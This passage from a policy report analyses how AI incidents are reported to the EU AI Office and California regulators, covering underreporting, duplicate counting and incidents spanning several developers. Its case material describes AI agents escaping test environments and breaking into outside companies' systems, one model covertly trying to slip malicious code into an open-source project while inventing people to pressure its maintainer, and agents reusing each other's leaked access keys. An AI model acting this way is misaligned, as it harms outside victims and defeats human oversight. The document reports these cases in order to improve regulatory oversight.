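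The reports also suggest that detection can be slow. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes behaviour observed "in the last six months", which would mean since mid-March. Yet one report includes an upload of data to a public site the previous October. If that phrase is exact, OpenAI took around five months to notice the upload. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the company had lacked sufficient controls to catch these incidents.

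The framework is voluntary, applies only to OpenAI, and lets the company decide which track a case belongs on. Complex cases with outside victims, which officials most need to hear about quickly, have the loosest timetable. The framework will also make OpenAI's public record look worse than that of any competitor that discloses less, which gives OpenAI a commercial reason to want its competitors to follow the same rules. Chen said OpenAI hopes to inform shared standards and regulation.

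### Measured underreporting elsewhere

Nobody has measured what share of AI incidents developers report. Researchers in other fields have measured reporting rates by finding a second source of information about the same events.

Drug safety has the most evidence on under-reporting. Regulators rely largely on doctors to report suspected side effects. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared these reports with reactions researchers found by other means. Across the studies, a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. The median was still 85% in the 19 studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs.

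*Medical Devices* (US General Accounting Office, 1986) found that fewer than 1% of the hospital device problems it examined had reached the Food and Drug Administration. The agency was less likely to hear about more serious problems. Congress responded in 1990 by requiring hospitals themselves to report deaths and serious injuries linked to devices. AI law does not yet place an equivalent requirement on businesses that use frontier models.

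Even a legal duty to report can leave many incidents uncounted. American employers must record serious work injuries and answer a government survey about them. In *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness Is Missed by the Current National Surveillance System?*, Kenneth Rosenman and colleagues (2006) matched Michigan companies and workers in that survey against other records, including compensation claims. They found that the national system had missed 61% of the injuries and illnesses, or up to 68% when they included an estimate of cases missing from every source.

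Cyber incidents are probably the closest comparison, because the victim of an attack has a reputation to protect. The FBI spent seven months secretly inside the network of Hive, a group that extorted money by locking victims' computers, and so could see whom the group had attacked. In January 2023, FBI Director Christopher Wray said that only about 20% of the victims had reported to law enforcement.

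These percentages don't carry over directly to AI. A busy doctor may not bother with a form, but a frontier developer has a legal department and only a few incidents to consider, so it is likely to report a much larger share of them. However, the developer is reporting on itself, so it has more to lose than a doctor reporting someone else's drug. The method does carry over, because in every case the regulator could not have measured the gap from its own files.

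### Estimating the missing events

*Capture–recapture* is a way to estimate how many events appear on no list. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch 40 fish in a pond, mark them and put them back. Later they catch 30 fish and find marks on 12, or 40%. This suggests that the 40 marked fish make up about 40% of all the fish in the pond, so the pond holds about 100.

For incidents, the two catches are two lists. Suppose that an office has 40 reports from developers, outside researchers have a list of 30 events, and 12 events are on both:

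estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

Together, the lists contain 58 different events, so about 42 are on neither. The method works if officials match the lists correctly, no events enter or leave the population between the first list and the second, and being on one list doesn't change an event's chance of being on the other.

AI incident lists currently fail the matching test. The OECD's public monitor has several entries on the German wiki, with AI-written summaries. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) wrongly dates the start to May 2023, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) wrongly dates it to the spring of 2024. A third entry, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), merges the wiki incident with the attack on Hugging Face. Software that matched entries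 by date and description could easily count one episode as three. In the example, if such errors hid four of the 12 matches, the estimate would rise from 100 to 150.

Independence is even harder to get. The wiki is also in a separate public collection, the AI Incident Database, as *Incident 1668*, but both entries trace back to the same researchers and the press coverage they received. Lists that draw on the same source overlap heavily, which makes the estimate too low. If volunteers instead deliberately look for sites that a company hasn't acknowledged, their list overlaps less with the company's, and the estimate is too high.

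Some events also leave no public trace. One of OpenAI's six reports describes models passing messages through an internal company repository, which no volunteer could have seen. In a hypothetical set of 100 events, half are visible on the public internet. Outsiders find 20 of the visible events. Developers report 30 of them, because somebody might find those anyway, but only five of the hidden ones. If 12 events are on both lists, the formula gives 35 × 20 ÷ 12, or about 58, and misses most of the hidden events.

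Small lists make these problems worse. If the 14 sites in Axios's count and the 12 in Fortune's had six in common, the estimated total would be 28, but if they had only two in common, it would be 84. Nobody has published the overlap, and the volunteers were probably reading one another's findings. With three or more separately compiled lists, a statistician could model some of the dependence between them, but for now a capture–recapture estimate for AI incidents would be a rough guide at best.

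Officials could make a better second list by having outsiders search a random sample of a developer's agent transcripts, then checking how many of the events they found had been reported. If the outsiders found 20 events and the developer had reported three, or 15%, a year's total of 11 reports would suggest about 73 events. The AI Office could try this using its powers to demand documents and access to models. SB 53 gives Cal OES no comparable power, so California would need developers to agree or the Legislature to change the law.

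## Incidents that involve several developers or several authorities

Both laws make each developer responsible for reporting incidents that involve its own models. This makes it clear who has to report, but it works poorly when an incident involves more than one company. The same attack may involve models from two developers, or one supplier's mistake may cause problems at several developers. Even when an incident involves only one model, its developer, its testers and the victim may each have information the others lack. Officials then receive separate accounts, if they receive any, and have to work out which ones describe the same incident.

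### Four developers with the same tester

Irregular, a Tel Aviv start-up, tests AI models' hacking skills for leading developers before release. The break-ins that Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed in 2026 happened during Irregular's tests, as did a break-in by an OpenAI model that was separate from the Hugging Face intrusion. A setup error had left the tests connected to the internet.

Anthropic found the problem first, identifying three incidents on 24 July and telling Irregular on 27 July, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI about a similar case, which OpenAI (2026) made public on 4 August. Meta disclosed its case the next day, saying that its model had acted "in a manner similar to previously reported instances", according to CTV News. Google learned of its case at the end of July but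 believed it did not have to tell the public, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It confirmed the case in September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported it.

The cases have similarities beyond sharing a tester, Irregular. In Anthropic's most serious incident and in OpenAI's, Irregular had invented a target company whose name matched a real internet domain. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) describes the same coincidence in Google's case. Irregular told the BBC that Meta's case involved the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* (2026).

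If each developer had sent the AI Office a report, each report would have described a contractor's mistake, limited damage and a fix already in place. An official would probably have told that developer to supervise its contractors better and closed the file. Meta received similar treatment in Washington, where the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent a letter questioning "the adequacy of Meta's internal deployment safeguards", although Meta's competitors had used the same tester and had the same problem.

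An official who linked the four reports would learn much more, starting with whether any of the victims were the same. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* states that models belonging to several customers targeted the same real domain. Its owner may therefore have suffered break-ins by competing companies' models, but each developer's report would describe only what its own models did. The owner might not have been able to connect the break-ins either, since neither of the first two victims Anthropic reached had noticed anything.

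The official would also see how much of the industry's safety testing depends on one supplier, Irregular, and could ask it for a list of its other customers. The dates would show how long the fault had lasted, since Google's break-ins happened in May and Anthropic later found a fourth incident of its own from January. If someone had noticed the January incident at the time and traced its cause, Irregular could have fixed its tests months before Google's models used them. Reporting rules alone wouldn't have led to that earlier fix, because nobody detected the January incident until August.

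A linked record would also allow a rough comparison of the models, since several of them faced similar situations. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Google says Gemini "acted appropriately" because it took no information, apparently after it worked out that it was in the wrong systems. An unreleased Anthropic model also stopped, but it usually kept attacking when Anthropic reran the test from various points, and the company concluded that the good outcome may have been luck. An official with all four files could ask Google to run the same check on Gemini.

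Linking reports also reveals contradictions. Irregular traced the problem to a single test scenario, but Anthropic wrote that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. If Anthropic is right, the open internet connection was not confined to one badly named company, and fixing that scenario would not have been enough.

Irregular took only two days to get from Anthropic's warning to OpenAI's, which is faster than most public offices could manage, so the industry arguably handled all this without any government. But Irregular isn't a developer, so neither law requires it to report anything, and it has a reputation to protect. When it published its findings in August, it didn't say how many incidents there had been. It said it had waited for "all relevant customers" to comment publicly, but Google had not commented. A reader would have concluded that the problem had affected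 three developers.

Irregular also argued that the disclosures were "not materially separate incidents". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared root cause does not make several incidents into one. He is right, but the shared cause also matters. The incidents involved one faulty tester and four developers. Anthropic's four incidents, one each at OpenAI and Meta, and the three companies that Gemini entered add up to nine, but that total is too high if some of the victims were the same. A useful record would include all these numbers and define each one.

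### Two developers' models in a government test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident that July. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models and deliberately gave them internet access. In ten runs, agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to covertly add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press one of the project's maintainers to accept it. A maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

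The two companies' models also had some contact with each other. One agent had left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, with instructions for reusing its accounts. GPT-5.6 Sol then used an access key left in public by what OpenAI called "another lab's agent". That agent was presumably Anthropic's, since all the other actions on AISI's list came from Mythos 5.

In this documented case, models from competing developers took part in one event. If the developers reported separately, Anthropic would report that its model had left a key exposed, and OpenAI that its model had found one. An official would need both reports to see the most interesting part, which is that OpenAI's agent had continued from where Anthropic's stopped, though nobody had set them up to cooperate.

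Criminals can similarly split their work, using one company's model to find a weakness and another's to write the fraudulent emails. Each developer would see only what happened on its own service. The company that finds the evidence may also not be the one that made the model. In May 2026, Google discovered an attack tool that it believed AI had developed, but it did not think its own Gemini models were responsible (Gülen, 2026, *Google detects AI-assisted cyber exploit before mass attack*). Google had no model of its own to report on, and the model's developer may never have known about the attack tool. Companies do share some information. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the company shares intelligence about misuse with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to Anthropic.

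Probably no one had to report AISI's incident to either office. AISI ran the models but did not develop them, so any duty would have fallen on Anthropic and OpenAI. No SB 53 category seems to apply, because nobody was hurt and the deception category covers only a model that deceives *its own developer*. Mythos 5 was trying to deceive a stranger who maintains free software. Under the AI Act, failed attacks that did no known harm probably don't count as a serious incident, and they don't fit well into the Code of Practice's category for serious cybersecurity breaches.

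If the malicious code had got through and injured people, the two developers would have had to report on a test they had not run. AISI had the records of what the agents did, GitHub (the site that hosted the software project) had the account data, and the maintainers had the messages. Anthropic could add only what it knew about the model's training and how the model behaved when Anthropic repeated the test. The information was divided differently in the Hugging Face intrusion, where the victim disclosed the attack first, without knowing whose agents had carried it out.

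The developers would also have depended on AISI to tell them about the activity. AISI detected it on 28 July, and OpenAI heard about it on 3 August, when California's deadline would have started to run. A less conscientious tester could take much longer. CTech reports that AISI gets access to models under voluntary agreements with developers. Those agreements would be a convenient place to set a deadline for notifying the developer and to list the records the tester must hand over. OpenAI has said it will work out clearer notification procedures with its outside testers.

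### How duplicates arise

Like the German wiki case, the Hugging Face intrusion has duplicate entries in the OECD's incident monitor, with at least three in total. The first entry records that the attackers took no customer data. *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* adds dates and the FBI's involvement. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* adds four more platforms, mentions stolen data and includes human rights among the types of harm.

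OECD created two entries for the Meta case on the same day. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) names Irregular, reports that the model modified the victim's systems and classes the harm as economic. *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) doesn't mention Irregular, reports no damage and classes the harm as reputational. Four days later, OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) combined the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases under Irregular's name. Linking the cases was useful, but the older entries remained, so anyone who counts entries will count Meta's case three times.

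A government office working from official reports should do better than a monitor that relies on news articles. But it would still risk counting one event as several whenever a developer, a tester and a victim each described it in their own words. Journalists face this problem too. AISI stressed that its 19 actions "were not separate incidents", but CTech's article refers to 17 of them as incidents.

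### Linkage as a procedure

The simplest remedy is a shared event number. Software security has used shared identifiers for decades. A newly found flaw gets a public identifier, and everyone who writes about the flaw uses it. Irregular could have issued a number when it began calling its customers in July, and each customer could have put it on any report to a regulator. However, somebody has to recognise the connection before a number can be shared.

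For everything else, officials have to compare reports and judge how likely it is that two of them describe the same event. Some details are much better evidence than others. With invented but plausible figures:

| Detail on which two reports agree | Chance of agreement if they describe the same event | Chance if they are unrelated | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | 95% | 10% | 9.5 |
| Date, to within a week | 80% | 5% | 16 |
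| Victim | 90% | 1% | 90 |

If an office has 40 reports, they form 780 possible pairs. Perhaps ten of those pairs are duplicates, so the odds that a random pair is a duplicate are 10 to 770, or 1 to 77. Each matching detail multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. If two reports agree on the tester and the date, the odds become 9.5 × 16 ÷ 77, or about 2 to 1, which justifies a phone call but doesn't prove that the reports are duplicates. If they also name the same victim, the odds rise to about 178 to 1. The calculation slightly overstates the odds because it treats the details as independent, when a busy tester will produce unrelated reports that share both its name and a date.

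The victim's name is therefore the most valuable detail in this example. Developers usually leave it out of their public statements, for good reason, but they could include it in confidential reports. The Commission's template covers who suffered the harm, while SB 53's four items do not.

To find a common *cause*, an official should match reports by supplier, software or type of test rather than by date. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in January and Google's in May, so a search for reports from the same week would not have connected them. Neither law's incident form specifically asks for the supplier, software or type of test, so the AI Office is better equipped to find duplicates than shared causes. Cal OES would depend on developers including these details in their short descriptions.

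The official's choice of cause also matters. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together incidents with different failures. OpenAI's agents found their own way out before attacking Hugging Face, Irregular's tests were online by accident, and AISI had allowed internet access on purpose. The common factor, in his view, was that nobody was monitoring the tests. An official who sorted the reports by how the models got online could tell Irregular what to repair, while one who sorted them by who was monitoring could advise every developer and tester. The record should allow both, so each report needs several cause labels.

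Once officials have found a duplicate, they should attach both reports to one event and keep the originals. The later OECD entries on Hugging Face were duplicates, but they contained facts that the first entry lacked. Where two reports disagree, as the Meta entries do about damage, officials can ask the developer which is correct. They can also link each event to a separate record of its cause. Several events would be linked to a single record for Irregular's tests, which would settle the argument between the company and Woodward.

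None of this needs sophisticated technology. In August, Willison (2026) created a blog tag for accidental cyberattacks by AI "to keep track of them all", and later added Google's case to it.

### Three states with one definition

Reporting to American states can also create duplicates. New York and Illinois share California's definition of a critical safety incident, as Arnold and Llerena noted, but each state collects its own reports. One serious incident could therefore produce three reports from the same developer, and anyone who added up the states' totals would count it three times.

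The shared definition makes the reports easy to match, because a deception incident in California is also a deception incident in Illinois. But officials still have to interpret the definition. Cal OES decided that the Hugging Face intrusion fell below the threshold, and Mission Local writes that SB 53 did not cover the Anthropic and Meta incidents either. A New York official could reasonably interpret the same wording differently. The two states would then have different totals for the same year, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the same models had shown more dangerous behaviour in New York.

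A common event number would solve the counting problem if developers had to put it on every state's form. The states could also agree on how to interpret the definition, which would help developers as much as officials.

### Passing reports to other governments

According to Counsel Stack's copy of SB 53, Cal OES or the state's attorney general can send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". They can also send whistleblowers' reports to the same recipients, so the attorney general could give Cal OES a disclosure that it would otherwise never receive. Before sending anything, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security.

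The list doesn't mention foreign governments. It doesn't clearly include other states either, because "state agencies" in a California statute most naturally means California's own. It also leaves out the internal-use summaries. Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that some state laws restrict sharing what developers disclose about internal use, since this information is perhaps the most likely to matter for national security. They argue that most of the work is done once a company has produced a report, and that a state agency with little authority can't do much with the report alone.

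The federal government could also become the main recipient of incident reports if Cal OES accepts an equivalent federal reporting rule, as SB 53 allows. A developer that chose to follow the federal rule would have to declare this to Cal OES, and breaking the rule would then violate SB 53. Cal OES must withdraw its acceptance if the rule stops being equivalent. The rule can be a guidance document, so Congress might not have to pass a law. Mission Local noted in September that the country still had no comprehensive AI law.

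Letting developers report under a federal rule instead of to Cal OES could improve the overall data, because one federal office would receive reports that now go to several states. It could also make California's data worse, because each developer chooses for itself and some might switch while others kept reporting to Cal OES. A fall from ten reports one year to four the next might then mean only that two large developers had switched. Cal OES could avoid this by accepting a federal rule only if the state also receives copies of the reports.

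According to Arnold and Llerena, Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission and EU member states to share information with non-EU countries with which they have confidentiality agreements. They want the United States to use this provision because the AI Office will receive information that could be useful to American public safety. However, an agreement with the US federal government would not necessarily cover California. Reports from Cal OES might have to go through the federal government to reach the AI Office, and so might European reports sent to California.

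The two offices could link some reports without exchanging them in full. If the AI Office asked whether Cal OES had anything about a particular tester in July, a yes or no would be enough to show whether the case was worth pursuing. Lawyers for both offices would need to confirm that even such a short answer was allowed, but it would reveal far less than a full report and could arrive the same day.

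## What the EU AI Office does with the information and what it publishes

After a provider's report arrives at the AI Office, officials can contact the provider, demand documents, test the model, order its withdrawal or impose a fine. Article 55 of the AI Act covers only what the provider must do, so officials have a lot of freedom in how they respond. Legislators gave them strong powers over individual companies but wrote very little about comparing companies or informing the public.

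### The steps after a report arrives

Officials usually begin with a technical compliance dialogue, and the European Commission says they may turn to formal powers when that isn't enough.

The Commission's first formal power is to request information. Article 91, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, lets it ask a provider for the documents the provider keeps under the Act and anything else needed to assess its compliance. If the provider doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

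When documents don't settle the matter, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the Office can also do so after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), in force since August, sets out the procedure. Testers can get access to the model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it, up to the level of access the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would record what the testers did, presumably so that the provider can't learn how the model is tested.

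Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle cases this way.

To fine a provider, the Commission opens formal proceedings, sends the provider its preliminary findings, and allows at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market because of an apparent infringement before opening proceedings.

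The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum is higher for companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a laboratory with a turnover of €100 million could be fined 15% of it. The European Commission's *Article 101*, which reproduces the law as it stood in July 2026, applies the same maximum to companies that ignore a request, refuse access to a model or give a misleading answer. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% or €7.5 million, for ignoring a request or refusing access.

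| Step | What the Commission can do | Use for comparing developers |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Ask questions informally | Possible if officials ask every provider the same things and record the answers in the same way |
| Request for information | Demand documents and answers | Good, because the same questions can go to many providers |
| Evaluation | Test a model with deep access | Good, if the same test is run on several models |
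| Measures | Order a fix, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Little, since each order concerns one provider |
| Fine | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Very little, since the evidence concerns one provider's conduct |

### How the procedure discourages comparison

The Commission could send the same expert to test several developers' models, and that expert would be well placed to say which of them was unusual. The regulation allows the Commission to keep a standing list of experts. When it assesses an expert's independence, it must consider any earlier evaluations the expert has done for it and their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, but neither automatically disqualifies them.

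Evidence from one company can also reach a competitor's lawyers. Suppose the Commission accuses developer A of supervising its testing contractor badly, and supports this with developer B's incident report about the same contractor's mistakes. A must receive every document mentioned in the Commission's preliminary findings, with B's secrets blacked out. The Commission must also normally let a few named outside lawyers and experts working for A read the whole file without redactions. These lawyers and experts may not pass anything on to A, and the Commission can withhold a document in exceptional cases. Even so, B might write its next report more cautiously.

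This right of access generally doesn't cover the Commission's internal documents or the scientific panel's. Officials can therefore compare companies A and B in an internal memo without showing it to either company's lawyers. That protects the developers who supplied the information, but the public doesn't see the memo either.

### The August requests

Before August 2026, the AI Office had to rely on providers' voluntary cooperation, which was sometimes limited. In March, an official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but that larger ones were hesitant to share information, according to *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

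The first formal requests, sent from 24 August, went to more than 30 companies, according to both Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* and TIC's en la Web. Global Relay's article does not separate the two subjects, while TIC's en la Web describes two parallel sets of questions, one on safety and one on copyright and transparency.

Euractiv, which interviewed EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen that same week, gives the clearest account. It reports that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Separately, the Commission put safety questions to some developers of the "most advanced" models. Virkkunen didn't name these developers or say how many there were. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

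This fits with the extra Article 55 questions that Mätzler describes. More than 30 companies therefore probably received some kind of request, and a smaller number, which the Commission has not disclosed, probably had to answer questions about safety.

The safety questions covered several subjects:

- **Security.** Virkkunen wanted to know how developers protect their models and buildings, so that neither people nor AI can steal a model. She later added that this included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.
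- **Outside testing.** The Commission asked how much access developers give to external evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside.
- **Monitoring.** It also asked how developers watch what people do with a model after its release.

These questions are sensible after a summer in which several models got out of tests run by an outside contractor, but they mostly concern a company's practices. A developer could describe its monitoring in great detail without mentioning anything the monitoring had found.

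### The October requests and possible proceedings

The Commission's tone hardened on 11 September, when its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control and pointed out that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In October, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about their incidents. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to Constantin, who cites Euronews. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes the questions, some of which came from the scientific panel. The companies had to account for every instance of a model breaching containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they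 had since changed in their risk assessments and safety practices.

The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to an article from the news outlet Rapporteur summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The article describes the questions as a request for additional information, which could mean a second round in November or a later account of the October requests.

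On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or delay until January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Both accounts can be true, since officials can prepare a case while they read the replies.

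Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment, though lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies to internal testing. The Commission could open proceedings without first finding an infringement, and a fine could take much longer. Christoph cites the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, as a precedent. The Commission opened its first DSA case within months of the main duties taking effect in August 2023, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

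### Whether similar questions amount to aggregation

A shared questionnaire solves part of the comparability problem because every company answers the same questions at about the same time, whereas incident reports arrive at different times and describe different events. If eight providers named the firms that test their models, and five named Irregular, the tester in the summer's incidents, an official comparing the answers would not have to wait for an incident to see how heavily the industry relied on it.

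Someone has to put the companies' answers into a table to compare them. Article 91 ties each Commission request to the compliance of the provider that receives it, so the AI Office could easily assign each company to a different official, who would check only that company's answers against the law. The Office would then have eight separate assessments and might never notice what five of the companies had in common. The Commission hasn't said how it analysed the August replies.

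Virkkunen told Euractiv that some providers did not receive the August request because officials had already been in close dialogue with them. This saves those companies some work but makes comparison harder. The AI Office may know a great deal about them from meetings and emails but have no answers from them to put in the table beside the others.

The October question about containment is more useful for building an industry-wide picture. It covers *all* breaches of containment, with no threshold of harm like the one in the definition of a serious incident. The answers should therefore include escapes that did no damage, and a company would have to mention even events it considered too minor to report. An incomplete answer can lead to a fine.

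If the AI Office put this question to every provider of a model with systemic risk once a year, it would have a nearly complete record of the escapes that developers had detected. It would also need to define "containment" and ask how many records each company had searched. Article 91 probably allows such a question, because an escape can be relevant to whether a provider has met its Article 55 duty to assess and reduce risk.

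According to public accounts, only OpenAI and Anthropic received the October questions, although Google's and Meta's models also got into other organisations' systems during Irregular's tests. The AI Office may have asked Google and Meta in August or in private. If it didn't, it lacks information from two of the four developers known to have had the same problem. The October round is best described as two parallel investigations that could become the start of an aggregated record.

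### What the public can see

The Act requires one public document that would help outsiders follow this work, a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under *Article 52*, the European Commission must publish the list and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. A complete list would show which models the reporting duties cover, but not what had gone wrong with any of them. In September, the Commission declined to say which versions of the models were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen. A current and detailed list would have answered much of that question.

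Most public information about the AI Office's supervision comes from press briefings, speeches and short news items. These have revealed the topics of the office's questions and two of the recipients, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not the answers or the number of incident reports the office has received.

The Commission also publishes studies it has commissioned. Its study on risk responsibilities, released in October, interprets one commitment in the Code of Practice from its wording, context and purpose. The study compares the commitment with good practice in other safety-critical industries and gives providers a list of priorities. It is a legal analysis and does not summarize what developers have reported.

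Article 112 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to report on the functioning of the AI Office by August 2028. A public report on the whole Act is due by August 2029 and every four years after that. Either report could include incident figures, but the article doesn't require them, and any figures for the summer of 2026 would appear two or three years later.

The closest thing to an industry-wide picture is a "stocktaking" of AI developments from November 2026, which covered capabilities, incidents, industrial uses and the automation of AI research. The AI Office discussed it on 16 November with the Advisory Forum, which represents outside interests (European Commission, *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*). Two days later, the AI Board, made up of member state representatives, discussed the same subjects (European Commission, *AI Board holds its tenth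 meeting*, 2026). Recent incidents had also been on the Board's agenda in September (Brinsa, *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, 2026).

The Commission's accounts of the two November meetings each describe the stocktaking in one sentence and don't link to any document. The stocktaking could be a careful synthesis of confidential reports or a few slides based on the news, and neither account includes a figure or finding that would help an outsider tell which. If it draws on developers' submissions, the AI Office has already begun to aggregate them.

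### Whether the AI Office must publish incident data

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents involving general-purpose models, but the Act does not require the AI Office to publish aggregate data on them. Article 101 requires the Commission to tell the AI Board about fines "as appropriate", but not to tell the public. The July 2026 regulation on evaluations and fines does not require publication either. It lets the Commission ask companies to mark the business secrets in its decisions, so officials probably expect to publish some decisions, but each would concern only one provider.

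The regulation doesn't stop the Commission from publishing totals. It protects information obtained in proceedings only to the extent that it contains business secrets or other confidential material, which a count of incidents by cause usually wouldn't. The Commission can also disclose information that a company claims is confidential if there is an overriding interest in doing so, but it must first give the company a week to object.

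The DSA sets a stronger duty to publish than the AI Act does. Article 35 requires a board of national regulators, working with the Commission, to publish a yearly report on the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks that large platforms and search engines have reported, along with good practices for reducing them. Both laws have companies assess their own risks, so the AI Act could have included a similar requirement to report publicly on what the companies' assessments have in common.

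### The argument over confidentiality

The Commission's case for dealing with companies privately and one at a time rests mainly on cooperation. It presents its dialogues as a way to improve providers' practices as well as check them, and a company will probably describe a weakness more frankly if it doesn't expect the press to report it. The Commission says the AI Office also promises confidentiality to whistleblowers and others who use its reporting tools. Some submissions contain details that could help an attacker, and a company under investigation has a right to answer before the Commission announces conclusions. Working case by case is also the obvious choice for an office with about 40 people working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

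There are so few frontier developers that even anonymous statistics can identify one. If the AI Office reported one serious cybersecurity breach in July 2026, readers would think of OpenAI. A quarterly table of incidents by type would have the same problem in most of its cells.

These are good reasons to keep individual files closed for a while, but they don't justify publishing nothing. The larger providers were hesitant to share information in March even though the AI Office was dealing with them in private, so confidentiality alone doesn't produce openness. The power to fine companies for incomplete answers now gives them another reason to cooperate. Anonymity is also much easier to preserve when publishing findings about causes. For example, a finding that several developers relied on one contractor whose tests were connected to the internet would help a company unaware of the problem,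 while revealing little about any one developer.

Most critics have asked for tougher enforcement rather than public synthesis. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports domestic criticism of the pace and resourcing of the Commission's work. In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain published an open letter to EU leaders, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's later newsletter, they want the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and withdrawals where necessary, and they want the EU to be able to verify what providers declare about their computing use and test results.

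Verification would make any later synthesis more trustworthy, because combining unchecked claims does not make them more reliable. But the Commission could meet all these demands without telling the public anything about the industry as a whole.

Christoph comes closer to arguing for public synthesis. He says that binding commitments could become a powerful tool if the AI Office uses them early and transparently, and that regulators in other countries could build on European information if it is useful and portable. If the information stays in a private dialogue in Brussels, a regulator in Tokyo can't use it, and neither can a developer that wants to avoid its competitors' mistakes or a member of the European Parliament who has to decide whether the definition of a serious incident is too narrow.

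The AI Office could start by publishing the November stocktaking. The Advisory Forum's two new co-chairs work for a digital rights group and a Portuguese AI company, so officials presumably left out anything too sensitive to share with people outside government. Publishing the same version would have little downside and would let outsiders see whether the AI Office is combining the information developers give it.

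## Scientific panel alerts as a cross-developer signal

The AI Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts can help the AI Office notice problems shared by several developers by sending it warnings called qualified alerts. The panel is well placed to spot these problems because its work isn't tied to any one company. However, the law describes an alert as a warning about a single model, and the panel can't freely read the files that would best reveal a shared weakness.

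### The members

The Commission appointed the panel's members on 1 June 2026 under Article 68 of the Act, for renewable two-year terms, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The panel held its first meeting that summer and first met in person on 23 November. Its members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

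Most panel members work at universities, and the rest at public-sector, independent research or civil society organisations, according to the European Commission. They include Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, and Hjalmar Wijk, who investigated the Hugging Face intrusion for METR.

The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) sought experts in subjects such as model testing, cybersecurity and biological weapons. It also listed poor coordination or conflict between AI models as a subject, so the Commission was at least considering risks that involve more than one model.

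### How an alert works

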